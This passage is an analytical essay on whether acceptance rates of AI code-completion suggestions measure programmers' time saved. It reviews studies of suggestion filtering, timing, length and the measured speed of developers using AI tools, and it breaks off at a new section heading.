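Acceptance is hard to predict. For programmers who weren't in the training data, the model that sees the suggestion was right 81.1% of the time, while always predicting rejection would have been right 78.9%. This small gap understates how well the model ranks suggestions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion at random, it scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time. The most useful inputs were Copilot's own confidence and the suggestion's length, and a model with only those two ranked the accepted suggestion higher 71% of the time.

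Mozannar and colleagues tested CDHF on a held-out fifth of their log data from 535 Copilot users. At a cautious setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It would also have avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions. At a more aggressive setting, with no attempt to avoid generating suggestions, it would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

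Programmers accepted 8.7% of the suggestions that the aggressive filter hides and did not accept the other 91.3%. The 8.7% matters because they accepted few suggestions overall. Out of every 100 suggestions in the test data, programmers accepted 22.5. The filter hides 52.9 of the 100, including 4.6 that they accepted, which is a fifth of all acceptances.

Of every 100 suggestions originally shown, 47.1 remain after filtering and 17.9 of those are accepted, so the acceptance rate rises from 22.5% to 38%. The paper reports 45.6%, which Mozannar and colleagues expected to be an overestimate. Its formula correctly finds that the accepted suggestions lost to the filter make up 4.6% of all those originally shown, but then applies that percentage to the accepted suggestions alone. It therefore removes about one acceptance per 100 suggestions instead of 4.6. The same error affects the cautious setting,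 where the paper reports a gain of 7.2 percentage points and a direct count gives 5.8. The filter still raises the acceptance rate by about two thirds, though the paper's figure implies that it doubles.

Whether the filter saves time depends on how much time programmers lose without those 4.6 suggestions. If we ignore waiting and treat all suggestions as average, hiding 52.9 suggestions saves 52.9 × V of checking and loses 4.6 × (W − E) of benefit, so the filter saves time only if W − E is less than about 11.5 × V. If programmers spend three seconds checking a typical suggestion, the ones they accept must save less than about 35 seconds each. This seems likely when most suggestions are a line or two. But if programmers would have rejected most of the hidden suggestions after a half-second glance, the limit falls to about six seconds, and the filter could easily slow them down.

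The average also obscures the effect of filtering more aggressively. Moving from the cautious setting to the aggressive one hides roughly 28 more suggestions per 100, and programmers had accepted about 12% of these. This extra filtering saves time only if W − E is less than about 8.5 times V. The comparison is rough because the two settings use the models differently, but it explains why filtering can save time at first but lose time when it becomes more aggressive. The acceptance rate can't be used to detect this, because it keeps rising as long as the filter removes suggestions with a below-average chance of acceptance.

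All of this assumes that programmers would have behaved the same way with the filter on, which a replay of old logs can't establish. Live tests by de Moor and colleagues at JetBrains suggest that they wouldn't. A classifier set to block about 20% of completion requests reduced the number of completions generated per user by only 13.8%. The researchers think users changed how they worked with the assistant, which created more opportunities for completions.

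### Fewer suggestions with as many acceptances

Jackson and colleagues report that the Tab model trained with their method made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher accept rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the release to September 2025. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same. The aggressive version of CDHF would have cut that number by a fifth.

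This is close to the best result an acceptance-based method could achieve. If the accepted suggestions are as useful as before, the programmer keeps the whole benefit and spends less time checking suggestions they would have rejected. But training can change the suggestions, so the same number of accepted suggestions could contain less code, or code that was easier to write. Jackson and colleagues report neither the size of accepted suggestions nor the time users took.

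Microsoft's report on the unified Copilot model describes a change that is easier to interpret because the model stayed the same. The new version of Copilot sometimes showed a suggestion in grey text and, after the user ignored it and moved the cursor, showed it again as a proposed edit. In a randomised test, suppressing the repeat reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% and ignored ones by 5.8%. The number of accepted suggestions didn't change significantly, and neither did the number of accepted characters still in the file after 30 seconds or five minutes.

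Users are unlikely to accept a suggestion they have just ignored, and checking it again still takes time, so the theory predicts that hiding it will help. The estimates do not rule out a loss of up to about 7% of acceptances, and suggestions took 4.3% longer to appear. Even so, this is better evidence than a rise in acceptance rate, because it measures interruptions and retained code separately.

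In another test from the same report, going back to an older technique for speeding up the model made suggestions take 11.4% longer to appear. Users saw 8.4% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.9% fewer. Because both numbers fell by nearly the same proportion, the acceptance rate barely changed. A team tracking only that rate would have missed both the slowdown and the drop in accepted suggestions.

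### Choosing the moment

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) varied how long an assistant waits before offering a suggestion. In the first phase, it made a suggestion after every keystroke. In the second, it waited for a fixed time, between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds depending on the day. In the third, it adjusted the delay every minute, waiting longer if the programmer had recently accepted few suggestions and less if they had accepted many. A language model classified the programmer's activity as writing new code or debugging, and the delay stayed within 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging.

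Acceptance rose from 4.9% with no delay to 15.4% with fixed delays and 18.6% with adaptive ones. Al Awad and colleagues also counted "blind rejections", which programmers made within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read the suggestion. These fell from 8.3% of suggestions with no delay to 1.1% with fixed delays and 0.3% with adaptive ones. Most of the improvement in both measures came from adding a fixed delay.

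Part of the rise in acceptance comes from how suggestions are counted. With a suggestion after every keystroke, somebody typing a ten-letter name might reject ten suggestions before pausing and accepting the next. Waiting for the pause removes those ten rejections from the count, whether or not they slowed the programmer down. The study also had only nine regular users, and they went through the phases in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may explain some of the rise.

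A delay can also waste the programmer's time, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure. If the programmer has stopped to wait for help, the whole delay is added to τ. For a suggestion that saves 4 seconds and takes 1 to check, an extra second of waiting raises P* from 25% to 50%. For one that saves 24 seconds and takes 3 to check, it raises P* only from 12.5% to about 17%. A delay that suits long suggestions may therefore be too long for short ones.

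Copilot waited 200 milliseconds before showing suggestions it had already stored, and Microsoft's teams tested removing that delay. Dismissals rose by an estimated 14%, plus or minus 26 points, and acceptances didn't change significantly. The teams kept the delay, but the test had too little data to show whether such a short pause helps.

### Predicting from the programmer's history

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Its predictor, CSAP, was right 97.3% of the time on the most recent fifth of the data. Developers had accepted about 10% of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time.

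CSAP's result is still impressive. Developers had rejected 98.6% of the suggestions that it predicted they would reject, and it correctly identified 86.4% of those they had accepted. As a filter, it would have hidden about 90 of every 100 suggestions, including one or two that developers accepted. By the same reasoning as for CDHF, this saves time unless accepting a suggestion saves more than about 70 times the time it takes to check one. If CSAP worked as well in live use, that would be a strong case for filtering by predicted acceptance.

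The predictor relied most on the version number of the developer's editor. Without it, accuracy fell to about 90%, no better than always predicting rejection. The company said that editor versions were correlated with versions of the underlying language model, and Jiang and colleagues think that the model's suggestions had fallen behind newer programming libraries. But the editor version could also reflect other changes between releases, so a predictor that relies on it may fail at the next update.

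The other strong predictor was the share of suggestions the developer had accepted over the previous week. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code differed little between accepted and rejected suggestions. CSAP therefore identifies people and periods with high acceptance more than it identifies good suggestions.

Al Awad and colleagues found that recent acceptance was also the most influential signal in their behavioural filter. An expert who types quickly and rejects most suggestions has a short writing time and therefore a high P*, so it is probably right to show them fewer suggestions. But a programmer who accepts nearly everything and fixes it later has a long editing time, so their P* may also be high. A filter based on past acceptance would show this programmer more suggestions, even though they might be better off with fewer.

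Such filters can also become self-confirming, because programmers can't accept suggestions they aren't shown. If a programmer rejects several suggestions during a difficult task, the filter may show them few afterwards, so there are few new responses to indicate that the task has changed. De Moor and colleagues face a version of this problem at JetBrains, where they have to switch off the existing filter to collect unbiased training data for a new one. This makes the product considerably worse for the users affected.

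Filtering alone also can't explain all of the rise in acceptance that Al Awad and colleagues reported. Programmers went from accepting suggestions on 18.4% of all requests to 22.2%, including requests the filter blocked, and hiding suggestions can't by itself raise that share. In an earlier offline test, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that programmers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. If it had blocked the same proportions of the suggestions shown before its introduction, programmers would have accepted about 27% of the remainder, compared with the 34.2% of shown suggestions they accepted once the filter was in use. Perhaps programmers became more receptive when the assistant interrupted them less, which would be a benefit of the filter. They may also have learned to use the tool better or moved to easier tasks.

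A bad filter can be worse than no filter. The company in Jiang and colleagues' study already used one based on simple features, such as the number of lines before the cursor. In their test, developers had accepted about 13% of the suggestions this filter marked for rejection, slightly more than the 10% they accepted overall. Hiding the same number of suggestions at random would have lost fewer acceptances.

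None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measured how long programmers took to finish their work. In their study of delays, Al Awad and colleagues call acceptance a stand-in for usefulness and propose measuring task-completion time in future. Mozannar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that filters like theirs were known to raise acceptance, but that only a study comparing people working with and without a filter could show whether it made them more productive.

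## How maximising acceptance picks the wrong suggestion

A filter decides whether to show a suggestion the assistant already has. But a language model can write many suggestions at the same point in the code, so the assistant also has to choose which one to show. Acceptance is a worse guide to this choice than to the decision whether to show a suggestion at all.

Suppose an assistant could complete the current expression or fill in the rest of the function. The programmer would accept the short completion 90% of the time, save 5 seconds by accepting it, and take 1 second to check it. They would accept the longer one only 50% of the time, but it would save 40 seconds and take 4 to check. Ignoring waiting time, the expected savings are:

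Short: 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 seconds

Long: 0.5 × 40 − 4 = 16 seconds

Both suggestions are worth showing because their chances of acceptance exceed the break-even probabilities of 20% and 10%. An assistant that maximises acceptance shows the short completion, which saves 12.5 seconds less on average than the longer suggestion would. The longer suggestion would still save slightly more time if the programmer accepted it only one time in five.

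Mozannar and colleagues explain how a company could easily end up ranking suggestions this way. Developers train chatbots on records of which answer people prefer, and a log of accepted suggestions looks similar if accepting a suggestion counts as preferring it to no suggestion. A model trained on the log can predict each candidate's chance of acceptance, and the assistant can show the one most likely to be accepted. However, the programmers in the log never chose between a short suggestion and a long one, so the log contains no direct evidence of which they would have preferred.

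### Why the highest-scoring suggestion is often short

An answer can be completely right only if its beginning is right, so the beginning is at least as likely to be right as the whole. Mozannar and colleagues therefore expected that ranking by acceptance would favour offering a good multi-line suggestion one line at a time. By the same reasoning, it would also favour even smaller pieces, down to a single token (the unit of text a language model produces, often a word or part of one).

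Suppose a programmer types one token per second and needs to write a line of 12 tokens. If the assistant suggests one token at a time, the programmer accepts 98% of the suggestions but spends a second checking each one. Each suggestion then saves 0.98 × 1 − 1 = −0.02 seconds on average, so the whole line takes 0.24 seconds longer. If the assistant suggests the whole line at once, the programmer accepts it 70% of the time and spends 2 seconds checking it, which saves 0.7 × 12 − 2 = 6.4 seconds on average. Maximising acceptance would therefore favour the single-token suggestions, even though they lose time.

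Phone keyboards have a similar problem. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) cites evidence that selecting a suggested word can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. At that rate, accepting a suggestion for the last two letters of a word takes longer than typing them, even if the suggestion is certain to be right.

A different scoring rule removes the incentive to make suggestions very short. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) has a language model write several versions of the code and treats each as something the programmer might intend. It then looks for the suggestion that would be most useful on average across those versions. In a simple form of the score, each token the programmer can keep adds one point, each token they must delete subtracts one, and an empty suggestion scores zero.

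Suppose the next token has a 95% chance of being right. Adding it raises the expected score by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points, although it slightly lowers the chance that the whole suggestion is right. A token with a 30% chance of being right would lower the expected score by 0.4 points. The suggestion should therefore continue until the next token is more likely to be wrong than right. Ranking suggestions by the chance that every token is right instead favours stopping before any token that isn't certain.

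Johnson and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this score to decide where to cut off code completions. This method gave a better balance of correct and incorrect characters than stopping after a fixed number of lines or at the first improbable token. They compared the completions with code from existing files, so the test didn't measure programmers' time. Their system took between a second and a minute to run, which is too slow for suggestions at the cursor. They explored training a faster model to imitate it.

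### When short suggestions save more time

Short suggestions can be better. Suppose an assistant could suggest the next eight lines, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and the programmer would take 20 seconds to write each line. Checking any suggestion takes 2 seconds for the interruption plus 1 second per line. If the assistant offers the lines one at a time, each saves 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 seconds on average, for a total of 120 seconds.

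Suppose the assistant offers all eight lines as one block, and the programmer accepts it only if every line is right. The chance of that is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The block takes 10 seconds to check and would take 160 to write, so it saves about 59 seconds on average, half as much as the separate lines.

Dividing a suggestion lets the programmer keep the good parts when another part is wrong, but it interrupts them more often. Dividing the eight lines saves about 75 more seconds of writing and adds 14 seconds of checking. Dividing the 12 tokens saves about 3 more seconds of writing and adds 10 seconds of checking. Short suggestions are therefore a bad choice only when the fixed time each interruption takes is large compared with the typing time it saves. The undivided block of eight lines would save more time overall only if each interruption took more than about 11 seconds.

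The comparison also depends on the programmer rejecting the whole block because of one bad line. If they accepted the block and rewrote only the bad lines, it would save 134 seconds, minus the time spent finding and deleting those lines. The block contains 0.8 bad lines on average, so it would save more time than the separate lines if finding and deleting each bad line took less than about 17 seconds.

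Programmers respond to long suggestions in both of these ways. For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 people use Copilot and distinguished two kinds of use. In "acceleration", the programmer already knows what to write and wants to write it faster. In "exploration", they aren't sure how to proceed and use suggestions to find out.

Participants who were accelerating wanted help with the piece of code they had in mind, often a single line, and many found longer suggestions distracting. One rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study, partly because of such distractions. Participants who were exploring were more willing to accept a large block and cut it down. One accepted a 40-line suggestion because it was close enough to modify.

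The best length can therefore change within a single session. Some researchers have used a fixed length cap as a baseline for more complex ways to decide where a suggestion should stop, but a cap that suits a programmer who is accelerating will be too low when they are exploring.

When Copilot offers code line by line, programmers also sometimes accept a line provisionally because they can't judge it until they see later suggestions. In a study of 21 programmers by Mozannar and colleagues, participants accepted 98% of the suggestions they had decided to check later, and these were about as long as the ones they checked first. Dividing code into pieces can therefore raise acceptance partly by making each piece harder to judge.

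Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, built both kinds of checking cost into a reward for software that completes ordinary sentences. They measured the reward in units of the time needed to type one character. Showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts a suggestion of L characters with probability P, its expected reward is:

(P − α) × L − β

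α is the time it takes to read each character and β is the fixed time it takes to look at the suggestion, both as fractions of the time it takes to type a character. The default values are 0.077 and 0.115, based on 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move the eyes to the suggestion and back, and 521 to type a character. With these values, a one-character suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 19%, while the threshold for ten characters is about 9%. The reward is also much higher for 20 characters with a 50% chance of acceptance (8.3) than for three characters with a 90% chance (2.4).

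Chitnis and colleagues then tested nine people at a keyboard and found that looking at a suggestion took only about 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing and 50 if it didn't, whatever its length. When checking is this quick, very short suggestions can be worthwhile. In simulations, they found no evidence that training on this reward made typing faster than a fixed confidence threshold did. However, the participants were copying sentences, so they only had to see whether the text matched, whereas programmers have to decide whether code is right. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, even suggestions that people checked before accepting took 7 seconds to check on average, including any further checking afterwards.

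### An experiment on correct solutions

Mozannar and colleagues tested their prediction about short suggestions on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, each with a written description and a correct solution, typically about seven lines long. They trained a model on Copilot's log to predict acceptance from the suggestion and the text before it, without any information about the session.

The model then scored every beginning of each solution, from the first token alone up to the whole solution. In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained only the written description. In three others, it also contained the first one, two or three lines of the solution. Since every candidate came from a correct solution, a good ranking would usually put the complete solution first.

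With only the description in the prompt, the highest-scoring suggestions were spread almost evenly from the shortest to the longest. With lines of code in the prompt, a suggestion from the first fifth of the range scored highest in over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 for an even spread. In at least 40 problems, the first token alone scored highest, and that token might be just the word "return".

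The even spread isn't reassuring either, because it means the model didn't generally favour complete answers over fragments. The risk of a longer suggestion going wrong can't justify choosing a short one in this experiment, because none of the longer ones went wrong. Still, the model chose something beyond the first fifth in most problems, so the bias was far from absolute.

Mozannar and colleagues note that the model learned only from suggestions Copilot showed, so if Copilot tended to show short ones, that could explain part of the bias. Maximising acceptance still wouldn't correct it. They also note that the model used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a piece of text, and that these may have introduced distortions that fine-tuning a language model would not.

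The model may also have overestimated how often people would accept many of the fragments it scored. Copilot probably seldom stops in the middle of an expression, so these fragments were unlike anything in the model's training data, and no programmer saw them. But an assistant trained to maximise a learned score will exploit the score's mistakes as readily as its accurate predictions. GitHub has also acknowledged that optimising Copilot for acceptance favoured short suggestions.

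Data from two other companies seem at first to contradict this. Jiang and colleagues found little difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions, and developers whose suggestions had been longer on average over the previous week were more likely to accept the next one. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers using CodeCompose, Meta's in-house coding assistant, accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at about the same rate, 29%.

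Both results compare suggestions made in different situations. Meta, for instance, offered multi-line suggestions only at certain points, such as just after an engineer had started a new function. But when an assistant decides how much of one answer to show, it chooses between a short and a long version in the same place, and the short version is more likely to be right.

### Overvalued acceptances and undervalued rejections

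Maximising acceptance can also pick the wrong suggestion when the options are the same length. The simplest case involves text that the programmer was about to type anyway. One of Barke and colleagues' participants typed most of a function call and immediately accepted the rest. Suppose such a suggestion has a 95% chance of acceptance, saves 2 seconds if accepted and takes half a second to check. It saves 1.4 seconds on average. A call to an unfamiliar library might have only a 40% chance of acceptance but save a minute of searching if accepted. If it takes 5 seconds to check, it saves 19 seconds on average. Maximising acceptance would still favour the first suggestion.

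Maximising acceptance also overvalues plausible code with a hidden fault. One participant in the *Grounded Copilot* study accepted code that opened a file in read-only mode, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. They didn't find the cause, spent a long time adding unrelated code, and never finished the task.

A few faults like this can outweigh many small savings. Suppose a suggestion would take 30 seconds to write and 3 to check, and programmers accept it 90% of the time. If one in ten accepted copies contains a fault that takes ten minutes to repair, repairs average 60 seconds per accepted copy. Programmers then lose an average of 30 seconds each time the suggestion is shown, despite its high acceptance rate.

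Programmers reject many suggestions with visible errors within seconds, so acceptance penalises those errors but not the ones programmers miss before pressing Tab. If two suggestions have equally serious errors, the one whose error is harder to notice will score higher. Training on acceptance could therefore reduce obvious mistakes while leaving subtle ones in place or making them more common.

When a programmer accepts code only to inspect it, acceptance overvalues the suggestion, because it counts as a success before the programmer has decided whether to keep the code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), about an assistant for Ansible, software that automates the management of computer systems, calls the ordinary acceptance rate misleading for this reason. It proposes counting a suggestion as accepted only if the user changes less than half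 of it. By that stricter measure, users accepted 49.1% of suggestions.

Acceptance undervalues rejected code that gives the programmer an idea. A participant in Barke and colleagues' study noticed Copilot checking that two users of a chat program were different people, and said they probably wouldn't have remembered to do this at first. A programmer can take such an idea and write the code themselves. Another participant copied the only line they needed from a long suggestion, the declaration of a data structure. A score based on accepting the whole suggestion wouldn't count this help.

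An assistant that maximises acceptance may also undervalue staying silent or asking a question when the programmer's goal is unclear. Suppose the programmer might want any of four things, all equally likely. A suggestion takes 8 seconds to check and saves 60 seconds if it is right. A single guess saves 0.25 × 60 − 8 = 7 seconds on average. If the assistant keeps guessing until it is right, the programmer checks an average of 2.5 suggestions and saves 40 seconds. If the assistant first asks a question that takes 5 seconds to answer, it can then offer the right code straight away, which saves 60 − 8 − 5 = 47 seconds. But a question contains no code to accept, so a system that scores each action by its own chance of acceptance gives no credit for asking.

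Waiting can help in the same way. Chitnis and colleagues consider a user who has typed "th" and might want "this" or "they", which the next letter will distinguish. They prove that software that plans for future suggestions will sometimes wait when software that considers only the next suggestion would guess. But this happens only when reading suggestions takes much longer than they measured, and even then the two approaches disagreed in only about 2% of simulated situations. The case for waiting is probably stronger in programming, where a little more information from the programmer can determine many lines of code.

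### Rate, number and characters

Companies can count acceptance in at least three ways: the acceptance rate, the number of acceptances, and the number of accepted characters. Ignoring waiting time, the formula for time saved is P × (W − E) − V. The acceptance rate is the average of P over the suggestions shown, and the number of acceptances is the sum of P. The number of accepted characters multiplies each suggestion's P by its length, which approximates P × W if longer code takes longer to write. None of the three subtracts checking time (V) or editing time (E).

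For the worked examples above, the expected results are:

| | Acceptance rate | Number of acceptances | Accepted code | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens, one at a time | 98% | 11.8 | 11.8 tokens | −0.24 s |
| 12 tokens, all at once | 70% | 0.7 | 8.4 tokens | 6.4 s |
| Eight lines, one at a time | 90% | 7.2 | 7.2 lines | 120 s |
| Eight lines, all at once | 43% | 0.43 | 3.4 lines | 59 s |

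All three measures favour dividing the code in both examples, although dividing it saves time only for the eight lines. Counting characters does give the right answer when the choice is between a short expression and the rest of a function, because it accounts for how much code the programmer gets.

Maximising the acceptance rate favours showing only the suggestions most likely to be accepted. This worked well in Al Awad and colleagues' study of delays. With no delay, programmers accepted 267 of 5,460 suggestions. With adaptive delays, they accepted 192 of 1,032. The rate nearly quadrupled while the number of acceptances fell by 28%. If the programmers did the same amount of work in both phases, which they may not have, the delays left them with 4,428 fewer suggestions to check and 75 fewer acceptances. That saves time unless the average lost acceptance would have saved more than 59 times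 as long as it takes to check a suggestion.

Showing more suggestions raises the number of acceptances, as long as programmers accept some of the extra ones. Dunay and colleagues describe a change that cut the median time to generate a suggestion by 29%. Engineers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, but the acceptance rate fell by 1%. Dunay and colleagues think some of the extra suggestions appeared at unpromising moments, such as when an engineer had just rejected one and typed a single character.

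If engineers treated the other suggestions as before, they accepted the extra ones about two thirds as often. If the original acceptance rate was close to 29%, that means they accepted about one in five of the extra suggestions. These would then save time overall if accepting one saved more than about five times as long as it took to check one. That seems plausible for many suggestions, in which case the number of acceptances was a better measure of this change than the acceptance rate.

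Counting accepted characters can reveal benefits that don't show up in the other two measures. At Meta, multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions engineers saw but 42% of the characters they accepted. On average, a multi-line suggestion produced nearly four times as many accepted characters as a single-line one, even though the acceptance rates were about the same. When Meta introduced multi-line suggestions, engineers at first saw fewer suggestions because the longer ones took more time to generate, but the share of keystrokes saved rose from 9% to 13% over the release. A team that tracked only the number of acceptances might have abandoned the feature.

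The choice of measure also affects how important an assistant appears. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), an earlier report on CodeCompose, covers 4.5 million suggestions shown to 16,000 engineers. The engineers accepted 22% of the suggestions, but these made up only 8% of their code, measured in characters.

Counting characters has its own bias, towards long and repetitive code. It also counts code in full even if the programmer soon deletes it. For example, one of Barke and colleagues' participants accepted a 15-line suggestion, kept its structure and deleted the contents of every branch. One Meta engineer complained that suggestions often began well and then continued for several unwanted lines. If the engineer accepts such a suggestion and deletes the end, the deleted lines still count.

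Even when suggestions really save keystrokes, they may not save time. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on a mobile keyboard that showed word suggestions always, never, or only when the suggestion was likely enough to be right. Showing suggestions more readily reduced the number of keyboard actions, and participants preferred it, but they typed more slowly on average. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* analysed 15,162 people typing on mobile devices and found that slower typists used suggestions more often, even though this slowed them down further. Some of these people may have accepted suggestions to save effort rather than time, and δ doesn't include that benefit.

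## Whether acceptance tracks time saved in studies of programmers

Researchers could tell that suggestions slowed typists down because they timed the typists copying short texts. Programming tasks take much longer and vary more, so researchers have usually measured either what programmers accept or how long they take, but not both. The best evidence for acceptance as a measure of time saved comes from a survey about how productive programmers feel.

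### Acceptance and feeling productive

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot. They asked how far users agreed with twelve statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and averaged each person's answers into a single productivity score. They could match 2,047 responses to Copilot's records of about four weeks of use.

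They then compared the score with many measures from those records, including how many suggestions each person accepted per hour, how many characters those suggestions contained, and how much accepted code remained after different lengths of time. Acceptance rate was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.24. Every measure of how much code remained had a weaker correlation, and the correlation was generally weaker over longer periods. Adding a second measure to acceptance rate, such as accepted characters per hour, improved the prediction only slightly.

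With so many respondents, a correlation of 0.24 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. Acceptance rate explains only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in how productive people said they felt. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that acceptance rate is good enough for coarse monitoring and that finer questions need other methods.

The larger limitation is that nobody timed these programmers. Somebody who likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it higher, whether or not it saves them time. Ziegler and colleagues checked whether the relationship arose because users of certain programming languages both accept more and feel more productive, and found that language accounted for only about a sixth of it. They also mention an earlier experiment in which 25 people used Copilot and a simpler completion tool. It found no significant correlation between participants'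 completion times and their survey answers, although with so few people it could easily have missed one.

The survey also compared different people using the same product, whereas a company that trains on acceptance needs to know whether the same people would be better off with a version whose suggestions they accept more often. A programmer may have a high acceptance rate because Copilot happens to suit their work, and a new model that raises everyone's acceptance rate wouldn't change how well Copilot suits that work.

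### An experiment that measured both

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded acceptance and time in the same experiment. They built a browser-based code editor and gave 243 people 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could. The tasks were to solve interview-style puzzles, rearrange a table of data, or change existing code. About 80% of the participants were students, although most had at least two years of professional programming experience.

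One group had no AI. Every other participant used one of seven language models, through either autocomplete, which offered a suggestion after a two-second pause, or a chat window. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, because a real assistant isn't told in advance what the programmer wants. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for one chat group added later, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

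Three kinds of model appeared in both forms: Meta's CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters, Meta's CodeLlama with 34 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task, and the last row of the table gives the difference from that average.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers copied from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
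| Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Change in time per task | +10 s | −64 s | −78 s |

GPT-3.5 came first on every measure. The smaller CodeLlama model had a higher acceptance rate than the larger one, but people using the larger one finished each task 74 seconds sooner on average.

The formula for time saved, P × (W − E) − V, shows how this could happen. If suggestions from both models take equally long to check, the larger model saves more time as long as each of its accepted suggestions saves more than 1.8 times as much as one of the smaller model's (9% divided by 5%). That is plausible for a model that writes correct code more often. The larger model's bad suggestions may also have been quick to dismiss. Afterwards, 54% of people who used its autocomplete complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller model. Some of its suggestions were unrelated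 to the existing code or in the wrong programming language. A programmer can reject a line in the wrong language at a glance, so it lowers the acceptance rate but takes little time.

### How far to trust the result

The case against acceptance in this experiment depends on how the two CodeLlama models rank, and the evidence for that ranking is weak. If programmers accepted suggestions from both models equally often, a gap as large as the observed one (5% versus 9%) would still appear in about one in five such experiments (p = 0.19). The 64 seconds saved with the larger model, compared with no AI, could also be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

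The times in the table also combine autocomplete users and chat users, while the acceptance rates come from autocomplete alone. The clearest difference in time between the two CodeLlama models was in chat, where people with the larger model were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Mozannar and colleagues report that the general pattern also holds for autocomplete alone, but each autocomplete group had only about 25 to 35 people.

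Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as those of the larger CodeLlama model, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Yet the average time per task differed by only 14 seconds. The true difference in time could be much larger or smaller, but these estimates are not evidence that time savings grow in proportion to acceptance.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, exactly as suggested, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model, so the smaller model was worst on both persistence and time. This is some evidence that persistence tracks time saved, but a measure unrelated to time would also rank that model last of the three one time in three.

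### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the survey of Copilot users, acceptance was more closely related than persistence to how productive people felt, but in the timed experiment persistence was more closely related to how long they took. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes.

The helpfulness ratings in the table support this explanation. Participants gave higher ratings to the kinds of model whose suggestions they accepted more often, and the larger CodeLlama model came last of the three on both measures. If Mozannar and colleagues had measured only how helpful people found the assistant, they too would have found that acceptance was a good guide. Participants also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although people with the same kind of model took about as long with either.

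Some factors that lower both acceptance and ratings may have little effect on time saved. For example, the larger CodeLlama model took about ten seconds to answer in chat, twice as long as the other two models, and its users complained about slowness most often. Its answers still seem to have saved more time than the smaller model's. Programmers can notice an irritating five-second delay more easily than a minute saved on a task.

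So acceptance seems to be a reasonable measure of whether programmers like an assistant. It would also be a good proxy for time saved if their opinion of the assistant closely matched the time it saved them.

### When programmers misjudge the time they save

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how well programmers can judge whether AI saves them time. The researchers work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

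Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they were wrong about how much difference the AI made, which they could never time directly.

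Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in this trial. All of them said they had to modify the AI's code, and 56% said they often made major changes. In the analysed screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand.

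Nobody had to use AI, even on tasks where it was allowed. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, but they carried on, which undermines the common defence of acceptance that programmers wouldn't keep accepting suggestions that wasted their time. They may have kept using AI for other benefits, since some said that working with it took less effort. If so, their acceptances are evidence that AI made the work easier, not that it saved time.

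The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and reviewers expected high quality. Becker and colleagues think AI may well save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also mostly studied chat and agents, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of suggestions at the cursor.

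### Newer tools and missing data

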